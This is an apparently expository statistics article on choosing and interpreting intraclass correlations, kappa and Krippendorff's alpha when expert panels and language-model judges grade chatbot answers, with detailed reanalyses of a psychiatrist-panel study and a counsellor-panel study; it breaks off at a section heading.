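Shrout and Fleiss label the single-rater forms ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1), and replace the second 1 with *k* for the mean of *k* raters. The one-way form fits a service that sends each chatbot answer to whichever three clinicians are free. The analysis then can't separate a clinician's strictness from an answer's quality, so rater effects count as error. In most expert panels, every member grades every item, which calls for one of the two-way forms.

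In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges rate six targets on a ten-point scale. Vanbelle (2009) reprints the ratings in *Agreement between raters and groups of raters*. The judges' average ratings range from 2.5 to 7.7, so the judges differ in strictness far more than the clinicians do.

| Form | Five clinicians: one rater / mean of five | Shrout and Fleiss's judges: one rater / mean of four |
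|---|---|---|
| One-way random | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.17 / 0.44 |
| Two-way random | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.62 |
| Two-way mixed | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.91 |

The choice of form hardly matters for the clinicians. For the judges it decides whether the ratings look hopeless or good.

The choice between one rater and the mean matters in both datasets. The two figures are linked by the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a single-rater ICC of *r* into *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for the mean of *k* raters. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth that reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean of 30 observers, then drew conclusions about individual observers. By the formula, one observer's reliability was only about 0.23. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could replace one expert should therefore compare it with the experts' single-rater figure. (The mean form of the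 two-way mixed ICC is the same as Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing that is easily confused with Krippendorff's.)

### Absolute agreement and consistency

The two-way random and two-way mixed formulas differ in one term. The random form includes the rater variance in the denominator:

absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

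consistency = item variance / (item variance + residual variance)

If one rater always grades two points above another, they have perfect consistency but imperfect absolute agreement.

Shrout and Fleiss tied absolute agreement to random raters and consistency to fixed ones. In *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, McGraw and Wong (1996) separated the two choices. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists their ten forms beside the original six. The choice is easier than the longer list makes it look. As Vanbelle explains, the formula for absolute agreement gives the same estimate whether the raters are random or fixed, and so does the formula for consistency. Whether the raters are random or fixed determines whom the result applies to.

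Consistency is enough when the raters' overall level doesn't affect the result the ratings are used for. The statistician John Bartko held in 1976 that consistency is never an appropriate notion of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss reply with a study in which one judge, or the mean of one fixed set of judges, rates everything, and the researcher then correlates the ratings with something else. The judges' overall level has no effect on that correlation, so penalising it would make the ratings look less useful than they are. Consistency is also enough when one model grades the answers of several chatbots and the evaluator only wants to rank the chatbots, because the ranking stays the same even if the model is always half a grade too harsh. But a developer who blocks every answer graded 3 needs absolute agreement, as does an evaluator who divides the grading between a model and some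 experts and then pools the grades.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating all three single-rater forms instead of choosing one beforehand. Nearly equal values suggest that the raters don't differ systematically in level. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the raters do differ, and the one-way ICC is misleading. The ratio MSR / MSE provides a formal test. It is about 32 for Shrout and Fleiss's judges, who clearly differ in level. For the clinicians it is 1.4, below the roughly 2.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. The clinicians may still differ in strictness, because the test has little power with only six items.

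The three forms can also give equal values because of how a table is laid out. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* reports that the three forms were identical for each essay topic. If a "first rating" column contains grades from many people, differences in their strictness are spread over both columns, and the three forms will agree however much the people differ.

### What the formulas take for granted

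The two-way random form assumes that the raters are a random sample from one population. Panels of clinicians rarely are, since evaluators recruit whoever is available and willing. The assumption is tolerable if the panel resembles the clinicians the evaluator wants to generalise to, and readers can judge that only if the study describes the panel members. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement*, based on guidelines that Kottner and colleagues published in 2011, therefore has separate entries for the population of subjects and the population of raters.

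The formulas also assume that the residuals vary equally for all raters and items. *Intra-Examiner and Inter-Examiner Reproducibility of Paraspinal Thermography*, a study in which two examiners measured skin temperature along the spine, explicitly assumes one error variance for every subject and observer. That assumption is hard to believe for a panel that agrees on some answers and splits on others, though it may be reasonable for a thermometer. In the invented table, the variance of the clinicians' grades within each of the six answers ranges from 0 (the stated lethal dose) to 1.0 (the reply that named no service). The one-way ICC uses the average, 0.42, which is not close to the variance for the answers on which the clinicians agreed or disagreed most. An ICC can therefore summarize a whole set fairly without showing which answers the panel disputes.

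The ICC also treats the grades as evenly spaced numbers, so the step from 1 to 2 must mean as much as the step from 2 to 3. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data*, point out that the numbers on an ordered scale are only labels and any distance between them is arbitrary. If the clinicians regard "unsafe" as much further from "borderline" than "borderline" is from "safe", and we code the grades as 1, 2 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3, their absolute-agreement ICC falls from 0.43 to 0.39. The change is small here but could be larger with other data.

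The assumption of normality matters mainly for the confidence intervals. The standard interval for the five clinicians' consistency ICC runs from 0.10 to 0.86. It is wide because there are only six items, and its limits are approximate because ratings on a three-grade scale can't be normally distributed.

### The model as one more column

Shrout and Fleiss describe absolute agreement between random judges as a test of whether the judges are interchangeable. Adding a model's grades as another column and calculating a two-way random ICC treats the model as another random draw from the experts' population. This assumes that the model's strictness comes from the same distribution as theirs, and that its residuals are as large as theirs and just as unsystematic. A model that favours long answers violates the last assumption because its errors on those answers share a cause, which is the kind of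 systematic error Elangovan and colleagues warn about.

The combined ICC is also a poor test of the model. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.43 for the five clinicians alone and rises to 0.51 when the model from the invented table is added as a sixth rater. If we replace that model with one that grades every answer 2, the ICC falls only to 0.35, even though the second model is useless because it gives sleep advice and a lethal dose the same grade. The ICC doesn't fall further because only five of the 15 pairs of raters include the model, while the other ten compare experts with each other. With ten experts, 45 of the 55 pairs would leave the model out, so a useless model would be even harder to notice.

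A table with one expert and one model avoids this dilution, but the rater variance then depends on a single difference between two averages. The formula can still be applied, but one expert and one model are not a sample that can show how much raters in general vary.

In the usual design, the experts represent a wider profession and the model is one particular system. None of the six forms quite fits this design, because each treats either all the raters as random or all of them as fixed. Calculating the experts' ICC without the model, and then comparing the model with each expert, is more informative than putting all the raters into one coefficient.

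### A model that always grades one step higher

A small example shows what each coefficient does with a pure difference in strictness. Suppose an expert grades four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a model grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The item means are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so MSI is 2 × 1.67 = 3.33. The raters' means are 2.5 and 3.5, so MSR is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Nothing remains after subtracting the item and rater effects, so MSE is 0, and MSW is 0.5. The three single-rater ICCs are then:

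- consistency: 3.33 / 3.33 = 1
- absolute agreement: 3.33 / (3.33 + 2 × 2/4) = 0.77
- one-way: (3.33 − 0.5) / (3.33 + 0.5) = 0.74

In a second set of answers, the expert gives 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the model gives 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the model is still one grade higher every time. The table gives all the coefficients for both sets, calculated from the formulas in this section and the previous one. It also gives the coefficients for each set enlarged to 100 answers, with every pair of grades occurring 25 times as often.

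| Coefficient | Expert 1, 2, 3, 4: 4 answers | The same pattern: 100 answers | Expert 2, 2, 3, 3: 4 answers | The same pattern: 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Weighted kappa, squared weights | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
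| One-way ICC | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

An evaluator could therefore report the same model as perfect, fairly good or worse than chance, depending on the coefficient. The Pearson correlation and the consistency ICC are unaffected by the shift. Unweighted kappa counts only exact matches, and there are none. The coefficients in between penalise the shift relative to the differences between the answers, so they fall in the second set.

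### Why several coefficients nearly coincide

In the 100-answer columns, the absolute-agreement ICC is almost the same as weighted kappa and Lin's coefficient, while the one-way ICC is almost the same as alpha. The reason takes only a little algebra. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the variances of the expert's and the model's grades, *c* their covariance, and *d* the difference between their mean grades. Over all the items, the average squared difference between the two raters' grades is

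*v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*c* + *d*²

Under Cohen's version of chance the covariance disappears, so the expected squared difference is *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *d*². With squared weights, one minus the ratio of the first quantity to the second gives

weighted kappa = 2*c* / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *d*²)

This is also the formula for the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin proposed in 1989 for comparing two methods of measuring the same quantity. The two are identical if the variances and covariance use *n* as the divisor. Lin's coefficient is the Pearson correlation multiplied by a factor for differences in level and spread. For the first and fourth of Shrout and Fleiss's judges, Vanbelle finds a correlation of 0.75 and a factor of 0.82, which give a coefficient of 0.62. In the shifted example the correlation is 1, so only the factor lowers the coefficient.

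The absolute-agreement ICC leads to the same expression as weighted kappa. With two raters, the item variance is *c*, because only the item effects make the two raters' grades vary together. The residual variance is (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2 − *c*, and the rater variance is about *d*²/2. The three variances sum to (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *d*²)/2, and the ICC is *c* divided by that sum.

The ICC and kappa differ in small samples because the ICC divides by *n* − 1 where kappa divides by *n*, and because the ICC subtracts from the rater variance the part that residual error alone would produce. With four answers, the ICC is 0.77 and kappa is 0.71; with 100, they are 0.72 and 0.71. Fleiss and Cohen published the equivalence in 1973, and Vanbelle and colleagues report that it holds with more than about 20 items.

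The coefficients that pool the grades (Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha) have a different chance term. The variance of the pooled grades is (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2 + *d*²/4, and two grades drawn from them at random differ by twice that on average, when squared. The expected squared difference is therefore *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *d*²/2, and the coefficient becomes

(2*c* − *d*²/2) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *d*²/2)

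The shift still counts in full as observed disagreement but only half as much in the chance estimate, so the coefficient is lower than weighted kappa. Liljequist and colleagues find that the one-way ICC has the same structure when raters differ in strictness, because it subtracts a fraction of the rater variance from both the top and the bottom of the ratio. Like alpha, it therefore estimates neither absolute agreement nor consistency, and they advise against using it in that case.

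The link also holds for categorical grades. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, Fleiss' kappa and alpha both equal 1 − MSW/V, where V is the variance of the pooled grades, computed with a slightly different divisor for each coefficient. The one-way ICC has the same form but uses its own estimate of the total variance, which converges with V as the number of items grows. In the previous section's example, where the expert and the model each flagged 10 answers and had five in common, pi is 0.444, alpha is 0.447 and the one-way ICC is 0.448. With more than two categories, the same relation holds if each category gets its own column of ones and zeros and the mean squares are summed across the columns.

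### Every coefficient depends on how much the items differ

All these coefficients compare disagreement with some measure of the spread of the grades, so they can change even when the raters stay the same. In the shifted example, weighted kappa is 0.33 when the expert uses only grades 2 and 3, and 0.71 when the expert uses 1 to 4 equally often. On a longer scale, with the expert spread evenly from 1 to 7 and the model still one grade higher, it would be 0.89. The consistency ICC stays at 1 only because this model makes no other errors, and with any residual variance it would depend on the spread too.

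The five clinicians' ICC is just as easy to change. If the evaluator adds one answer that all five call safe and one that all five call unsafe, their absolute-agreement ICC rises from 0.43 to 0.62, although they still disagree as much as before about the original answers. The two easy answers raise the item variance from 0.32 to 0.51 and, because they add no disagreement, lower the residual variance from 0.39 to 0.30. An evaluator who collects only borderline answers because they are informative will get a lower ICC for the same clinicians.

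The prevalence effect is a case of this dependence. When raters flag a share *m* of the answers, the variance of their grades is *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.25 if they flag half and 0.09 if they flag one in ten. The same number of disagreements therefore lowers kappa more when they flag one in ten. Vanbelle and colleagues see this as the simple explanation of the kappa paradox. They distinguish agreement (how close the raters' grades are) from reliability (how well the grades distinguish patients in a given population). If the patients are nearly all alike, reliability can be close to zero even when agreement is high.

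A low coefficient does not by itself show that the raters are unreliable, and two coefficients from different sets of items are not directly comparable. In the study of automated essay scoring, the ICC of a single rating in the test data ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 across topics. Without the variances, a reader can't tell whether the raters were less reliable on some topics or the essays on those topics were more alike.

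Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting how the items are distributed over the scale and at least one measure of disagreement that isn't divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The average distance between two raters' grades is the easiest such measure to interpret. It is exactly one grade in both versions of the shifted example. Vanbelle and colleagues found an average distance of 0.34 categories and a weighted kappa of 0.70, with squared weights, for three experts who classified 33 fetal heart-rate traces as normal, suspicious or pathological.

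Publishing the item, rater and residual variances would also help, because readers could then estimate the ICC for a set of items with a different spread. But that estimate assumes that the raters would disagree as much on the new items as on the old ones, which is doubtful if the new set contains more borderline cases.

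## Three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers on mental health

Jafari and colleagues had three US-trained psychiatrists grade the same 360 chatbot answers. The psychiatrists agreed so little that the researchers question whether expert grades can serve as a ground truth in mental health. Krippendorff's alpha for how well the answers set boundaries is −0.203, which the researchers interpret as systematic disagreement worse than chance. But the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the same grades is positive. The two coefficients have opposite signs mainly because one psychiatrist gave nearly every answer a 2.

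### The study and its coefficients

The researchers wrote 90 prompts from invented users. The prompts covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal ideation or reinforcing hallucinations, at three levels of clinical severity and three of directness. In an indirect prompt about drinking, the user mentions an after-work routine that has become "more... elaborate", while in a direct one the user says they drink far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

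Psychiatrist A, who treats children and adolescents, had four years of clinical experience. B, who treats adults, had thirteen, and C, who treats both, had eight. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, grading practice answers and discussing where they differed. Each then graded all 360 answers alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each answer. Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes followed.

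| Factor | Mean grade: A | B | C | ICC, one rater | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
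| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 0.269 | 0.147 |

The ICC here is the two-way random form for absolute agreement. All eight values fall below 0.40, which is poor under the guideline used in the study. Low agreement is not unusual in psychiatry, even when clinicians can see the patient. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the current diagnostic manual, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

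An ICC also falls when the items are similar, as many of these answers probably were. The average grades on the two harm factors are between 3.9 and 4.8, so most answers were near one end of the scale. For each of the four models, the psychiatrists' grades on those factors differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.55 or less. That isn't a large gap on a five-point scale, but it is large compared with the differences between the answers.

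### Which end of the harm scales is safe

The paper describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways. In the results, Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores mean more potential harm. They conclude that C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the answers as more dangerous and less adequate than the other raters did. But in the appendix rubric, a severity score of 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The likelihood scale also runs from near-certain harm at 1 to none at 5.

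The appendix is almost certainly right. The psychiatrists saw the full rubric next to every answer, and the methods section defines 1 as the worst grade and 5 as the best. If 5 meant the most harm, C's average of 4.73 would mean that four commercial chatbots had given potentially lethal advice nearly every time.

So C saw less potential harm than A or B did, while grading the answers lowest on boundaries and empathy. C's strictness therefore varies by factor. C's grades average 0.9 below A's on the six quality factors and 0.4 above A's on the two harm factors, where a higher grade means less harm. The "unified" outlook that the researchers attribute to C, in which answers are dangerous as well as inadequate, depends on reading the harm scale in the wrong direction. An evaluator who followed the results section when comparing the four models' harm scores would also rank the models backwards.

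### Why alpha is negative and the ICC is not

Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, derives the squared-distance form of alpha from a model in which each grade is the sum of an overall mean, an item effect and an error. The model has no rater effect, so if one psychiatrist always grades lower than another, the whole gap counts as error on every answer.

A large enough gap between two raters' average grades makes alpha negative even if they order the answers identically. Suppose one rater gives half the answers in a large set a 2 and the other half a 3, and a second rater always grades two points higher. Their grades correlate perfectly, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.11 and alpha is −0.60.

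With squared distances and many items, alpha for *k* raters is approximately

(item variance − rater variance/*k*) / (item variance + residual variance + rater variance × (*k* − 1)/*k*)

It is negative whenever the item variance is smaller than the rater variance divided by *k*. The ICC's numerator is the item variance alone, so a gap between raters can shrink the ICC towards zero but can't make it negative.

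We can check this for boundaries with the published figures. The three means, 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, have a variance of 0.82, and a third of that is 0.27. The item variance has to come from the ICC, which requires an estimate of how much each psychiatrist's grades varied. A used only grades 3, 4 and 5 and gave 170 fours, so a mean of 3.82 implies about 128 threes and 62 fives, with a variance of 0.49. C's variance was between about 0.2 and 0.5, while B's is unpublished. If the average was 0.4, the parts are:

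- item variance: 0.087 × (0.4 + 0.82) = 0.11
- residual variance: 0.4 − 0.11 = 0.29
- alpha: (0.11 − 0.27) / (0.11 + 0.29 + 0.55) = −0.18 before rounding

Any average from 0.32 to 0.65 gives an alpha between −0.20 and −0.12. The published value of −0.203 may have been calculated with a different distance, since Jafari and colleagues say only that alpha is suited to ordinal data. But the rater means are enough to produce a negative value of about that size.

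The item variance in this calculation equals the average covariance between pairs of psychiatrists. A positive ICC therefore means that, on average, when one of them graded an answer higher than usual, the others tended to as well. The 95% interval for the ICC, 0.051 to 0.123, excludes zero. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high on boundaries, the others systematically scored low. This fairly describes the raters' levels, since A was usually well above C, but not how they ordered the answers. If they had tended to order them in opposite ways, the ICC would have been negative too.

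The researchers also say that the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict on likelihood, severity and empathy, because alpha is slightly negative for each. But the intervals for all three alphas include zero, and the intervals for the corresponding ICCs are entirely above zero.

The psychiatrists still don't agree well on boundaries. By the same arithmetic, the consistency ICC, which ignores differences in level, is between 0.20 and 0.31. Differences in level account for most of the shortfall, but even after removing them, the psychiatrists' rankings of the answers are only weakly similar.

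The rater variance also depends heavily on who was on the panel. For A and B alone, it would be 0.04 instead of 0.82. Jafari and colleagues describe their ICCs as stable because the bootstrap intervals are narrow. Intervals that narrow presumably come from resampling the answers while keeping the same three psychiatrists, so they don't show how much the ICCs would change with a different third psychiatrist. That is the larger uncertainty if the result is meant to apply to psychiatrists in general.

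### A rater who almost always gives the same grade

C gave a 2 on boundaries to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. If C's grades had nothing to do with A's, we would expect C to give a 2 to about 157 of the 170 answers that A graded 4. C gave a 2 to 163 of them, only six more. The researchers take this 96% as evidence of fundamentally different standards, but it has to be compared with C's 92% across all answers.

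A's and C's grades are not quite independent. Among the answers that A graded 4, C gave 4% a grade other than 2, compared with 11% of the rest, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Jafari and colleagues don't say whether A gave the answers in that 11% a 3 or a 5. If they were mostly 5s, the two psychiatrists partly agreed about which answers were best, and if they were mostly 3s, they partly disagreed. Either way, the cross-tabulation mainly shows that C rarely gave any grade but 2.

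A near-constant rater lowers every coefficient that depends on how grades vary together. If C had given all 360 answers a 2, the grades in two of the three pairs of psychiatrists would have had zero covariance. In that case, even if A and B had ordered the answers identically, each with a variance of 0.5, the ICC would be only 0.14 with the published rater means. The actual ICC of 0.087 is therefore weak evidence about whether A and B agreed with each other, which a separate coefficient for each pair would show.

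The same problem affects comparisons with a model. A model judge that graded every answer 2 on boundaries would match C on 92% of the answers and A on none, but its kappa with each would be zero. An evaluator who recruited only C and reported raw agreement would conclude that the judge was excellent.

### Different standards or an ambiguous rubric

In the interview, C explained that high grades on boundaries were deliberately reserved for answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised how few did. C considered the reminder necessary because a chatbot has no information about how isolated its users are or what help they can reach. The other 28 answers averaged 3.6, so C used the upper part of the scale, presumably for answers that included the reminder. Psychiatrist A thought an appropriate referral acknowledged the model's limits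 well enough.

Both views are defensible, and they would lead to different products. An explicit reminder in every answer may reduce overreliance on a chatbot, but Jafari and colleagues note that it may also put off people who have no other support. Averaging the ratings doesn't resolve this disagreement. If A gives a 4 and C a 2, the mean is 3, which the rubric defines as a mildly over-directive answer with a partial disclaimer, and neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way.

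In interviews, the psychiatrists also showed a broader difference in priorities. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, B whether it would get the person to seek help, and C whether it suited the user's culture and stage of development. The researchers argue that more calibration would not remove these differences, and that psychiatrists pressed to agree might only be conforming. They also doubt that there is a correct grade for discussion to uncover, and B said that no objective test exists for a good response.

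This is a good reason to take the disagreement on boundaries seriously, but it's less convincing as evidence that better instructions wouldn't help. Grade 2 in the rubric describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. Grade 4 requires an answer to state the model's role clearly and recommend professional care when warranted. An answer with no disclaimer but a sensible referral fits neither description. C apparently gave priority to the missing disclaimer and A to the referral. If the rubric had asked separately whether the answer contained a disclaimer and whether it referred the user appropriately, the psychiatrists might have agreed on both points and disagreed only about how much a missing disclaimer matters. The data would then show that disagreement over values directly.

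The researchers also cite correlations between factors as evidence that the psychiatrists thought differently, but these are harder to interpret. Empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90 in B's grades, 0.40 in A's and 0.05 in C's. B's figure suggests that one overall impression drove both grades, while C's low correlation may only reflect how little C's boundary grades varied. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91 across the panel, which the researchers take to mean that the psychiatrists relied on a general sense of risk. But the rubric gives an answer with no harmful content a 5 on both scales, so when most answers are harmless, we'd expect a high correlation even from raters who fully understand the difference between severity and likelihood.

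Because the study had one psychiatrist for each outlook, it also can't separate a clinical philosophy from a personal habit. No one graded the same answer twice, so, as the researchers acknowledge, we don't know how much of the residual variance is each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), a news article from the university institute that partly funded the work, reports that the researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting. Their ratings of safety, empathy and correctness were split almost evenly. This suggests that the disagreement isn't peculiar to three people, but the evidence is weak because the poll was informal and the audience had just heard about the disagreement.

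In the same article, Jafari says that averaging doesn't reach the ground truth however many experts take part. This is right for disagreements about values but too pessimistic for the ordering of answers. More raters make the average order more stable if the ICC is above zero, as it is for all eight factors. The average order is worth having if the evaluator is content to let a majority of the profession decide.

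### Why pooling the factors raises the ICC

The ICC for all eight factors together is 0.269, higher than for six of the factors separately. The eight separate ICCs average 0.21. The pooled ICC is higher even though the psychiatrists did not agree better overall, because pooling treats each combination of an answer and a factor as an item, and the resulting 2,880 items can differ because the factors differ.

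The three psychiatrists' average grade was 3.16 on boundaries and 4.36 on likelihood of harm. All three graded the answers higher on likelihood of harm, so the ICC counts this difference as agreement about items. Adding a few easy answers to a test set has the same effect. Jafari and colleagues interpret the pooled figure to mean that about 27% of the variance in ratings reflects true differences between responses, but part of that 27% comes from differences between questions on the form. The separate values for each factor better measure how well the panel can tell a good answer from a bad one.

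### Disagreement by topic

The researchers used the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three grades from their mean, to find which topics divided the psychiatrists most. If two psychiatrists give an answer a 4 and the third gives it a 3, the deviation is 0.44. If the third gives it a 2, the deviation is 0.89.

The deviation, averaged over the eight factors, was highest for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602), followed by suicidal ideation (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). The other six topics ranged from 0.461 for ADHD to 0.495 for hopelessness. The psychiatrists disagreed about as much on hallucinations and delusions, both symptoms of psychosis, as on suicide and self-harm, which the paper emphasises as the areas of greatest disagreement.

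The mean absolute deviation can rank topics this way because, unlike an ICC, it doesn't depend on how much the answers within a topic differ. If the 36 ADHD answers were all about equally good and the suicide answers ranged from excellent to dangerous, ICCs might show the most disagreement on ADHD, even if the psychiatrists were further apart on a typical suicide answer.

One weakness of the deviation is that it includes differences in strictness, which are large here. The differences between the raters' means alone guarantee an overall deviation of at least 0.32, and the actual average is 0.52. The deviation also tends to be smaller when answers are rated at the end of the scale, where there is less room to differ. If hardly any ADHD answers were harmful, the psychiatrists could all give nearly all of them a 5 for harm, and the low deviation would partly show that the topic was easy.

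The ranking is also less certain than it looks. The difference between suicidal ideation and ADHD is 0.137, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256. That would be fairly strong evidence if this were the only comparison, but ten topics allow 45 comparisons, and these two topics are nearly the furthest apart. Each topic's 36 answers also respond to only about nine prompts, and the four answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence. The topics plausibly divide into four that are more disputed and six that are less disputed, but the order within each group could easily change.

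Jafari and colleagues recommend treating high disagreement as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review. This makes sense for topics, since a developer has good reason to be careful with suicide and psychosis. The rule would work badly for single answers on boundaries. C nearly always gave a 2, so an answer's deviation rises as A's grade rises, and the answers flagged for review would include many that A thought best.

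### Which comparisons between models remain meaningful

A panel with an ICC of 0.087 can still rank models. Each psychiatrist graded all four models' answers, so differences in strictness cancel when the models are compared. Averaging over 90 answers per model also removes much of the residual error. With the variances estimated above for boundaries, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.15 would be detectable.

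Cut-offs, however, require absolute agreement. If a developer had required a score of at least 4 on boundaries, 64% of the answers would have passed by A's ratings and fewer than 8% by C's. The share of a model's answers reported to set adequate boundaries therefore depends mostly on who rated them.

For the same reason, two models' average grades aren't comparable if they come from different panels. If a second psychiatrist as strict as C had replaced A, the panel's average boundaries grade would have been 0.56 lower, nearly four times the smallest gap the panel could detect between two models. To find out whether a new model improves on an old one, a developer needs the same psychiatrists to grade both models' answers, preferably mixed together and unlabeled.

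Comparisons between factors are less dependable, because the psychiatrists sometimes disagree about which factor deserves the higher grade. A graded the answers higher on empathy than on active listening, while B and C did the reverse. All three graded them higher on severity of harm than on boundaries, so they agree that these chatbots were better at avoiding harm than at stating their limits. But the difference was half a grade or less for A and B, and 2.6 grades for C.

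Even ranking models by their average grade on one factor assumes that the psychiatrists would put them in roughly the same order, and a near-constant rater may not order them at all. On boundaries, the mean absolute deviation was 0.92 for GPT-5's answers, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4's. Because C's grades were almost all 2 and A's never fell below 3, A or B, or both, probably graded GPT-5 higher than the other models while C mostly kept to a 2. GPT-5 would then have the highest panel average, but only by a standard that C rejects. Ranking the models separately by each psychiatrist's grades would show whether this happened.

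## Fifteen counsellors and four language models rate counselling transcripts

Jafari and colleagues' panel had only three members, so one psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer the same grade could distort every coefficient. One member's habits have less effect in a larger panel. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had fifteen counselling experts grade simulated sessions in Japanese and compared their average grades with the scores of four language models. For overall quality, they report a reliability of 0.25 for one expert and 0.84 for the mean of all fifteen, both calculated from the same grades.

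### The sessions, the experts and the models

In each session, one language model played a counsellor and another played a client with a problem at work. The first counsellor was GPT-4-turbo, told in a single line to be supportive and encouraging. The second was the same model with a detailed procedure that required two reflections before each question, and the third was Claude 3 Opus with that procedure. Each of the three counselled six clients, producing 18 transcripts.

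The experts rated the transcripts on five scales, each running from 1 to 5 in half points. Four of the scales come from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out clients' own reasons for changing. They measure how well the counsellor cultivates "change talk" (what the client says in favour of changing), softens "sustain talk" (what the client says for leaving things as they are), works in partnership with the client and shows empathy. The fifth measures overall quality. The experts had no joint training on the scales.

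Each expert chose how many clients to cover and graded all three transcripts for each one. Five experts graded all 18 transcripts, and three graded only one client's transcripts. Each transcript therefore has grades from 8 to 10 of the fifteen experts, typically 9. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 then scored every transcript three times.

| Scale | ICC, one expert | ICC, mean of 15 | Mean of 9 (recomputed) | Models' run-to-run ICC | Models' average minus panel's |
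|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 to 0.96 | −0.08 to +0.83 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.33 to 0.66 | +0.93 to +1.50 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.90 to 0.95 | −0.02 to +0.76 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.84 to 0.93 | +0.42 to +0.99 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.82 | +1.17 to +1.93 |

### How averaging raises an ICC

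The expert ICCs are the two-way random form for absolute agreement. For change talk, an ICC of 0.20 means that out of every 100 units of variance in single grades, 20 come from differences between transcripts. The other 80 come from differences in the experts' strictness, their particular views and their slips. Averaging over *k* experts does not change the 20, because they all graded the same transcript, but it divides the 80 by *k*, because independent deviations partly cancel. With fifteen experts, the 80 shrinks to 5.3 and the ICC becomes 20 / (20 + 5.3) = 0.79. The Spearman–Brown formula does this calculation in one step.

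But the typical transcript had nine grades. Dividing the 80 by nine leaves 8.9, which gives a reliability of 0.69. Kiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for fifteen experts don't directly estimate the reliability of the averages they used. The 0.69 is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for one expert's reliability runs from 0.10 to 0.39, which puts the reliability of a nine-expert mean between 0.50 and 0.85. For comparing the three transcripts of one client, 0.69 somewhat underestimates the reliability, since the same experts graded all three and their strictness cancels out.

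Averaging the experts' ratings raises the ICC for sustain talk from 0.03 to only 0.22 with nine experts and about 0.3 with fifteen. By the formula, reaching 0.80 would take 16 experts for change talk and about 130 for sustain talk. The low ICC for sustain talk is probably due to the transcripts. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so the counsellors had hardly any sustain talk to soften.

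### What a reliable average certifies

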